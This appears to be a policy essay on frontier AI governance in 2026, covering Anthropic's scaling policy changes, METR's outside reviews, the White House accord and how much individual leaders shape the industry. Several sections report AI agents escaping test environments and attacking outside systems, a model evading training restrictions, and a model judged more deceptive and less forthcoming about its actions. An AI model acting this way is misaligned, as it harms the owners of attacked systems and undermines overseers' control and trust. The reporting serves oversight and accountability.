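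The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards the new version as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

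Version 3.0 did add a public risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of planned safety work. It also requires security against insiders, and large advances in capability need approval from the chief executive, the board and the independent trust that elects most of the board, among others. Anthropic now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks every company should have to do. Mowshowitz points out that if the second list is what it would take to keep people safe, a company that does only what is on the first isn't doing enough.

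Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors went ahead, and Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Their reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, and a promise to stop alone matters only when others keep going. Anyone who trusted Anthropic partly because of that promise lost that reason to trust it in February. Amodei has more recently pledged that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but this doesn't replace the earlier promise, because he attached no test or threshold to the new one.

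### The acceleration threshold

The policy still contains thresholds, including one for recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

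Anthropic said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that it had also updated the threshold since its previous report. When a company revises a threshold and says in the same document that it hasn't reached it, an auditor should test that claim against both the old and new wording, even though the revision doesn't prove bad faith.

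On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The threshold applies in either case, so Anthropic's obligations are the same.

Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to have the promised protections in place, but not to pause. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that in its original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring didn't cover every internal and external deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. If 80,000 Hours describes the plan correctly, the monitoring was still incomplete two weeks before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

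### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic more closely than any other outside group whose findings are public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

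Three of its reviews from 2026 show how the relationship works:

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Automated research, in the February risk report | The report and some other non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report didn't establish it |
| 20 October | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough |
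| 5 November | Automated research, in the August risk report | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July |

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

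Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, although it removed nothing. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

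Their reason for agreeing that the risk was low is more worrying than it sounds. If people are safe mainly because models can't yet cause a catastrophe, each more capable model makes them less safe.

METR went much further for its November work, spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. Its best guess was that AI's help with research caused about 80 percent of the speedup. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Productivity and model improvement are different quantities, but the gap between the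 two figures is a good reason not to estimate acceleration from staff impressions alone.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development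 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, since publishing ways to speed up progress would add to the danger. But Anthropic's commercial interest also favours secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time but kept finding the support for it weak, so both defenders and critics of the company can cite METR truthfully. The direction of the faults is better evidence of how careful the company is. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no, understated the acceleration, and left out examples of weak monitoring, all of which made it look safer than it was. But Anthropic invited the scrutiny that exposed these faults. The August report also discusses several of the company's own lapses, including unmonitored agents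 with access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR's November findings cover only Anthropic, so they are no evidence that OpenAI or Google is moving more slowly.

The same findings can be used to check Amodei's call to slow down, which he published on 12 September, in the middle of METR's 11 weeks. Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, and in October METR still put Anthropic's pace at double the old rate. By then, the record contained no sign that Anthropic had slowed down. This doesn't break a promise, because Amodei wanted companies to slow down together and had committed Anthropic to act alone only on outside evaluators.

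### The incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI's test agents left their environment and attacked Hugging Face, so other companies had to ask whether their own agents had done anything similar. By 6 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a brief independent investigation of the OpenAI agents' behaviour, published on 26 August.

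Anthropic disclosed its incidents in two stages. On 30 July it described three, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made the fourth incident and the wider search public on 9 September. In all four incidents, a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet after they had been told they had no access.

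A model broke into someone else's system in January, and the public learned of it eight months later. Anthropic didn't know about the break-in, which is a failure of monitoring, but it doesn't seem to have been dishonest. The fourth case came to light partly because outsiders had asked for the transcripts, which is a good reason to give them access.

A company can also disclose all the facts and still describe them too favorably. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they then attacked real systems. Anthropic later retreated from that description, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

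A fairer comparison of companies covers how widely each one searched for incidents, how soon it told the people affected, and what it changed afterwards, as well as how many incidents it reported. Ranking companies by the number of reports alone would be a mistake, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none. If the public punishes whoever reports most, companies will learn to search less.

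### Who has embedded evaluators

Amodei promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Few safety promises in this industry have been put into practice within five weeks.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

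| Level | Who has it | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | METR, six people | Company laptops, office space, and about the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
| Middle | Nobody named | More information than at the lowest level | No approval needed; similar redactions |
| Lowest | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |

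Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication. None of the three reviews in the earlier table came from the new arrangement, so they can't show how well it works.

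Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. The companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, which removes one source of bias. But evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to be lenient, and only a law could remove it.

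OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At the White House, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to outside evaluation on much looser terms.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether those models are aligned, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

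The accord describes sensible practice, but its commitments are so loose that they would be hard to break. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing, and that the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". A company might satisfy the wording with an auditor who spent two days there and had no access to its best models. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI.

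The industry has made a similar promise before. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted then that nobody had specified who would do the auditing. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Five of the six companies that signed in 2026 had also signed in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft had signed in 2023 too, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the 2026 meeting without signing.

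That history is a reason to doubt the accord, but people can still use the accord to hold the companies to their promises. A director or journalist can ask each signatory to name its auditor and the members of its board committee, and to say when the committee will receive its first report. The signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, so a legislator who proposes that can quote them.

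### What Anthropic has given up

In October 2026 Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought didn't fit its image. The list included the weakened scaling policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

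Amodei says that Anthropic supported state regulation when that was politically dangerous, refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and held back its most capable models for months while it strengthened their safeguards. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, whom it wants as customers. He thinks these sacrifices far outweigh Calvin's list. He calls the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, and accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

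Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, agrees that it gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations compelled it in several cases. The biological filters seem the strongest example. Anthropic continually loses customers over them. Anyone who uses its models can confirm that the filters exist, but outsiders can't easily judge the lost sales without figures. Even a complete account of the sacrifices wouldn't settle whether Anthropic is careful enough. A company can give up a great deal of money and still build too fast, and people who fear a race object to ordinary business itself.

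### Whether there is a race to the top

Amodei's larger claim is that Anthropic's care spreads to its rivals. If that is true, it should show up in the dates:

| Practice | Who began it | What rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A policy that ties protections to danger thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI published one in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta in February 2025 |
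| A risk report with an outside review | Anthropic, October 2025 | Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a METR pilot in February 2026 |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, promised September 2026 | OpenAI promised them soon afterwards |
| Extra protections against biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI added its own in July 2025, but some rivals advertise looser filters, according to Amodei |
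| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Anthropic, September 2025 | None had followed by October 2026, as far as Amodei knew |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is perhaps the best example. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the danger of Anthropic's models acting against people was very low, and they published METR's review beside their own argument. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Less than four months later, three rivals let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their own companies, and METR reported the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

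Escape clauses have spread as well. Six months after Anthropic reserved the right to lower its protections if a rival was less careful, OpenAI gave itself a similar right. Each company can now cite a rival's carelessness as a reason to be less careful. No rival copied Anthropic's promise to stop even if others continued, which would have hurt Anthropic the most, and Anthropic dropped it, citing its competitors. The practices that rivals did copy mostly involved testing, writing and publishing, which take money and effort but don't force a company to give up its competitive position.

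Even the successful cases have other possible explanations. METR's predecessor organisation helped develop the idea of scaling policies and promoted it to every developer. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following May. The disclosures of summer 2026 followed a public embarrassment at OpenAI, which prompted them at least as much as anyone's good example did. Good practices have also started outside Anthropic. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers in March 2023, months before Anthropic had a scaling policy.

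Amodei's explanation is that rivals copy Anthropic when job candidates who turn them down tell them why. Nobody outside Anthropic has tested this. Recruiters or managers at OpenAI and Google could confirm or deny it, and their evidence would be stronger than his because they have no reason to flatter Anthropic.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, either. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and won the same policies there. Or OpenAI, with one fewer strong competitor, might have built more slowly and never needed them. The dates in the table are consistent with both possibilities. The table also records practices, not risk, so it can't show whether three more companies with safety policies offset one more company doubling its pace.

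Some claims about whether rivals copy Anthropic can still be shown to be false. The claims that they never copy it and that they copy everything it does are both false. Amodei could make his own claim easier to test by predicting, before Anthropic takes its next costly step, which companies will follow and by when. He could start with the speed limits he wants Congress to impose. If Anthropic adopted one on its own and no rival matched it within a year, that would be strong evidence that the race to the top doesn't extend to speed.

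## Judging how much individual leaders changed the course

People often attribute differences between frontier companies to their leaders, and they are sometimes right. They say, for example, that Anthropic publishes risk reports because of Amodei and that OpenAI releases products quickly because of Altman. But the price of chips, the need to raise money and the fear of rivals affect every company, so a leader can look decisive after doing what almost anyone in the job would have done.

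Four questions help to separate a leader's influence from those pressures:

1. What exactly was the decision? Nobody can test the claim that Altman started the AI boom. It is easier to ask what changed because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 instead of waiting.
2. Who had the authority to make it, on paper and in practice?
3. Which alternatives were live? An alternative counts if someone proposed it at the time, or if someone in a similar position took it.
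4. What were rivals doing at the same time? If they did the same thing without copying each other, circumstances probably explain it. If they acted differently under the same pressures, their leaders probably had more to do with it.

A large outcome doesn't mean that a leader had a large influence on it, though people often assume it does. If Google had been about to release something just like ChatGPT, Altman's decision would have mattered much less than the consequences of ChatGPT suggest.

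### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

The founding of OpenAI is unusually well documented because Musk's later lawsuit against the company made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Earlier in 2015 Altman had called on his blog for governments to regulate superhuman AI, so he knew of at least one alternative to building it.

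OpenAI's founding depended on very few people. Musk urged the others to announce a commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided, and Sutskever gave up a job at Google to lead the research. If either had stayed out, OpenAI might have started much smaller or not at all.

The effect of OpenAI's founding is harder to judge. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and Google was training transformer language models by 2018. Such models would almost certainly have arrived without OpenAI. But OpenAI made them much larger sooner than others did, above all with GPT-3 in 2020. Its founders probably affected when the technology arrived and who owned it more than whether it arrived.

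The dispute over control of OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 is a good test of the method. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking charge, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and Musk left the board. OpenAI created a for-profit arm the next year and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The two sides disagreed bitterly about who should run OpenAI, but both were willing to attach it to a profit-making business, so the cost of computing power explains the move to a for-profit structure better than Musk's or Altman's character does. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did, however, determine who controlled OpenAI by refusing Musk's proposal.

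Amodei's alternatives in 2021 are easier to identify. He left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic that February, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). He had written most of OpenAI's Charter, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports, so he had some influence there that he might have kept by staying.

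Christiano also left OpenAI around then, but he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied how to control AI and did not train frontier models itself. Its evaluation team later became METR. His choice shows that someone with similar worries and skills could leave without starting a competing lab.

Investors were eager to fund new AI companies in those years, and start-ups such as Cohere and Inflection also tried to build large models. None of them is at the frontier now, so it seems unlikely that another start-up would have taken Anthropic's place.

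### Holding back Claude and releasing ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it. The company explained in March 2023 that it had preferred to use the model for safety research, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Anthropic began offering Claude to the public.

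Other companies had chatbots too. Google had announced one called LaMDA in 2021, and DeepMind described another, Sparrow, in September 2022, but neither was open to the general public. Meta put its BlenderBot online that August, to little effect. In November it launched Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days because the model made things up. So several companies were developing the technology at the same time, but their leaders disagreed about whether to release it, and they controlled at least the date of release.

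OpenAI's board had little to do with the decision to release ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the release, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some executives had hurried the release because they worried that a rival's chatbot would appear first. Competition therefore influenced OpenAI, but only through a guess about what competitors would do, and at least two of the companies it might have feared had decided to wait.

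Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft added one to its search engine the next day. Without ChatGPT, they probably wouldn't have moved so fast. But so many similar systems existed that one of them would probably have become popular within a year or two. Altman's influence on the industry is best measured by how many months he sped it up, plus whatever advantage OpenAI gained by being first. Nobody can work out either precisely.

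Amodei's restraint changed much less than Altman's release because a company can start a race alone, whoever leads it, but can prevent one only if every rival also holds back. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies have similar models and each has a 20 percent chance of releasing one within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If one company firmly decides to wait, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If one decides to release, it rises to 100 percent.

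### The removal and return of Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. It had six members, including Altman and his ally Brockman, so the decision needed the votes of all four others. One of the four, Sutskever, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had considered firing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to him. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and four votes wouldn't have been enough on a nine-member board.

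Five days later Altman was chief executive again. Time attributes this to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares in the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had fired Altman left the board.

The staff had reasons to want Altman back besides the one his admirers can point to, that nobody could replace him. They were expecting to sell some of their shares at a very high price, and the directors never gave them a detailed explanation for the firing. The formal power to dismiss a leader is of little use if the employees and investors can leave with him. The board might still have prevailed if it had explained itself better or if the staff had had less money at stake.

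Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, and that his colleagues were much keener on the idea than he was. A merger could have changed the industry more than replacing Altman. Observer reports that Amodei rejected the proposal, while Sutskever remembered that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. If a handful of people had decided differently, two of the leading AI companies would have become one, and few other decisions in this history depended so much on particular individuals.

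### September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. In tests, it had also been more deceptive than its predecessor.

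OpenAI could have limited the model to selected customers, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That release echoed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

But recent events had made a release harder to defend. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be training offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. The company then paused work on its most capable models. Almost any chief executive would have hesitated to launch a more deceptive model a few weeks later. Jain's explanation also doesn't establish whether Altman, the board or the safety team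 made the decision, so it is better evidence about OpenAI than about Altman.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that the company was left to make it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and companies further behind have strong reasons to ignore safety problems and catch up. OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and the public has to trust it to do that safely. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

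The more a decision depends on one leader, the stronger this objection is, because the next leader may choose differently. A release could require both the company and the government to agree, so a government veto needn't replace the company's judgement. The company would still see the test results first, so the government would need a way to make it share them.

Amodei's essay of 12 September probably affected when his rivals spoke and what they discussed more than what they believed. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported a slower pace within days, but they may have reached that opinion independently after seeing the same events. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier, and OpenAI's chief scientist had criticised the race a few days before the essay appeared. Amodei's influence is clearer on the issue of outside evaluators, because Altman repeated Amodei's specific promise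 about them soon after Amodei made it.

### Who can overrule each leader

How much a leader can change also depends on who can stop them. Musk and Zuckerberg are the hardest to stop because other shareholders can't outvote them. Musk is entitled to about 42 percent of what SpaceX pays its shareholders but controls more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). Benzinga reports that Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta.

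At Google, Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu, and Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes that elect the board, so they could replace it if they agreed.

Altman has no such votes. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, who can dismiss him. But when this structure took effect in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, Altman among them, so the foundation was hardly an independent check. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had accepted the structure on conditions, including that a safety committee could halt a model's release. A specialist quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change that agreement to get a good price for its shares.

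A court might have overruled Altman as well. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). The nine advisory jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

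Musk filed the suit in 2024. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither clears them nor confirms Musk's accusations. Musk said he would appeal.

### The votes at Anthropic

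Anthropic's filing of October 2026 gives a single special share, Class F, 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. All the ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent. The founders own some of those too, worth about 1.6 percent of the total vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The votes therefore divide like this:

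| Who votes | Share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| The founders' special share | 50.1% |
| The seven founders' ordinary shares (7 × 1.6%) | 11.2% |
| All other ordinary shares | 38.7% |

If four founders disagree with Amodei, they have 50.1 percent of the vote from the special share and 6.4 percent of their own, or 56.5 percent in all. Even if the other two founders and every outside shareholder took Amodei's side, he would have only 43.5 percent. He can't win a vote without at least three co-founders, so he has much less personal control than Musk or Zuckerberg. But four people can outvote everyone else, and at the time of the share sale Amodei and his sister, who is Anthropic's president, each owned only about 1.3 percent of the company.

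Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes what happens if the founders fall out or leave. If a majority of them can't agree, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the ordinary votes. Outside shareholders would then decide most questions, because they hold more than three-quarters of the ordinary votes. The special share disappears after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, departures concentrate power, because two founders could control the share if only three were left.

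Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the special share gives its holder no say over those seats. In October the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace directors who refuse to. So in principle, the trustees could remove him even if all seven founders objected. The trust's own power has no expiry date, though Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing also provides for the possibility that its share will go away.

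The events of November 2023 are a reason not to rely on these rules alone. Amazon owns close to 11 percent of Anthropic and Alphabet nearly 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), but their shares have no ordinary votes. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board either, yet it helped bring Altman back. Amazon and Google also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so they could put pressure on its directors without voting.

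### How much leaders matter elsewhere

Economists have tried to measure leaders' influence by studying what happens when a leader leaves office by chance. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. These deaths came at roughly random times, so the state of the economy is unlikely to have caused them. Economic growth changed significantly more after these deaths than at other times, which would not be expected if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader who was one standard deviation better raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They found a strong effect in autocracies and no clear effect in democracies.

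William Easterly and Steven Pennings tried to identify which national leaders had affected their countries' economic growth. They reported in 2020 that growth under a leader is a poor guide to that leader's contribution, because so much of it comes from luck and from the country itself. So leaders can matter on average even if nobody can tell how much a particular leader mattered.

The best-known study of companies is *Managing with Style* (2003), in which Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 executives who had worked for more than one large American company. If an executive borrows heavily at one company and then at the next, the habit probably belongs to the executive. Accounting for individual executives explained about 5 percentage points more of the variation in companies' return on assets.

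But boards don't choose executives at random. A board that has already decided to cut costs will hire someone known for cutting them, and the cuts will then look like that person's style. To avoid this problem, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) studied companies whose chief executives had left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. Their policies changed no more than usual afterwards.

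A Danish study points the other way. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) compared companies' results when their chief executives were in hospital and when they weren't. Profitability and investment fell during the absences, most of all in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people. Nothing similar happened when other senior executives were in hospital.

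Frontier companies are growing fast and depend heavily on skilled people, so the Danish results suggest that their leaders matter more than most. If companies resemble countries in this respect, Jones and Olken's results suggest that Musk and Zuckerberg, whom nobody can outvote, have the most personal influence. But these studies measure a leader's effect on one country or company, and a better chief executive might double a company's revenue by taking customers from a rival without changing the pace of AI.

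### Inventions that several people make at once

The history of invention is a better guide to the whole industry. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They concluded that once the earlier knowledge exists, an invention depends little on any one person. But the list leaves out inventions that only one person made, so it can't show how common those are. Some of the inventors on it also knew about each other's work.

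Between April and August 2022, OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI each presented an AI system that turned written descriptions into convincing pictures. The systems drew on much of the same published research, so it is hard to argue that any one leader was essential. But the leaders made different decisions about access. Google kept its system private, OpenAI admitted users gradually, and Stability AI let anyone download its model.

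Even when an invention is inevitable, who will control it is still undecided. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, and the company that grew out of it dominated American telephony for a century.

### Which features of AI depend on its leaders

A leader has changed the course of AI, and not only of one company, if others under the same pressures chose differently and rivals couldn't simply cancel the effect. On that test, some features of the industry look much more dependent on leaders than others:

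| Feature | Did leaders choose differently? | Could rivals cancel the effect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing of releases | Yes, as in 2022 | They can cancel a delay, but not a release |
| Openness | Yes, as with the image models | They can cancel secrecy, but not a download |
| Spending on safety | Yes, within each company | Partly, by building faster and spending less |
| Military use | Yes, as in 2026 | Largely, by supplying the military themselves |
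| Reliance on outside money | Hardly at all | Does not arise |
| Basic methods | Hardly at all | Does not arise |

Military use is the clearest case in which a leader controlled his company's choice but not the result. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

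A federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Semafor reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos a week later. Two leaders with the same customer made different choices at the same time, and the military still got a frontier model. But Amodei's refusal may have had an indirect effect. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, and it might not have asked for them if Anthropic hadn't made them a public issue.

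Spending on safety is easier for a leader to control, because a chief executive can decide how many chips each team gets. OpenAI turned down the leaders of its superalignment team when they asked for more computing power. The effect of safety spending on the rest of the world is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the research works and whether rivals use it.

Releasing a model for download differs from the other choices because nobody can reverse it. Zuckerberg championed freely downloadable models in 2024 and became more cautious about them in 2025. Meta could withhold its later models, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

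## Dividing responsibility among those involved

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and said part of the slowdown would need the government's help. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that companies should "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. Each of them could point to someone else, as could the engineers, directors, investors and chip makers whose work frontier AI also depends on.

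### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named this problem, argues in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are all equally guilty or all equally excused, however much each of them did.

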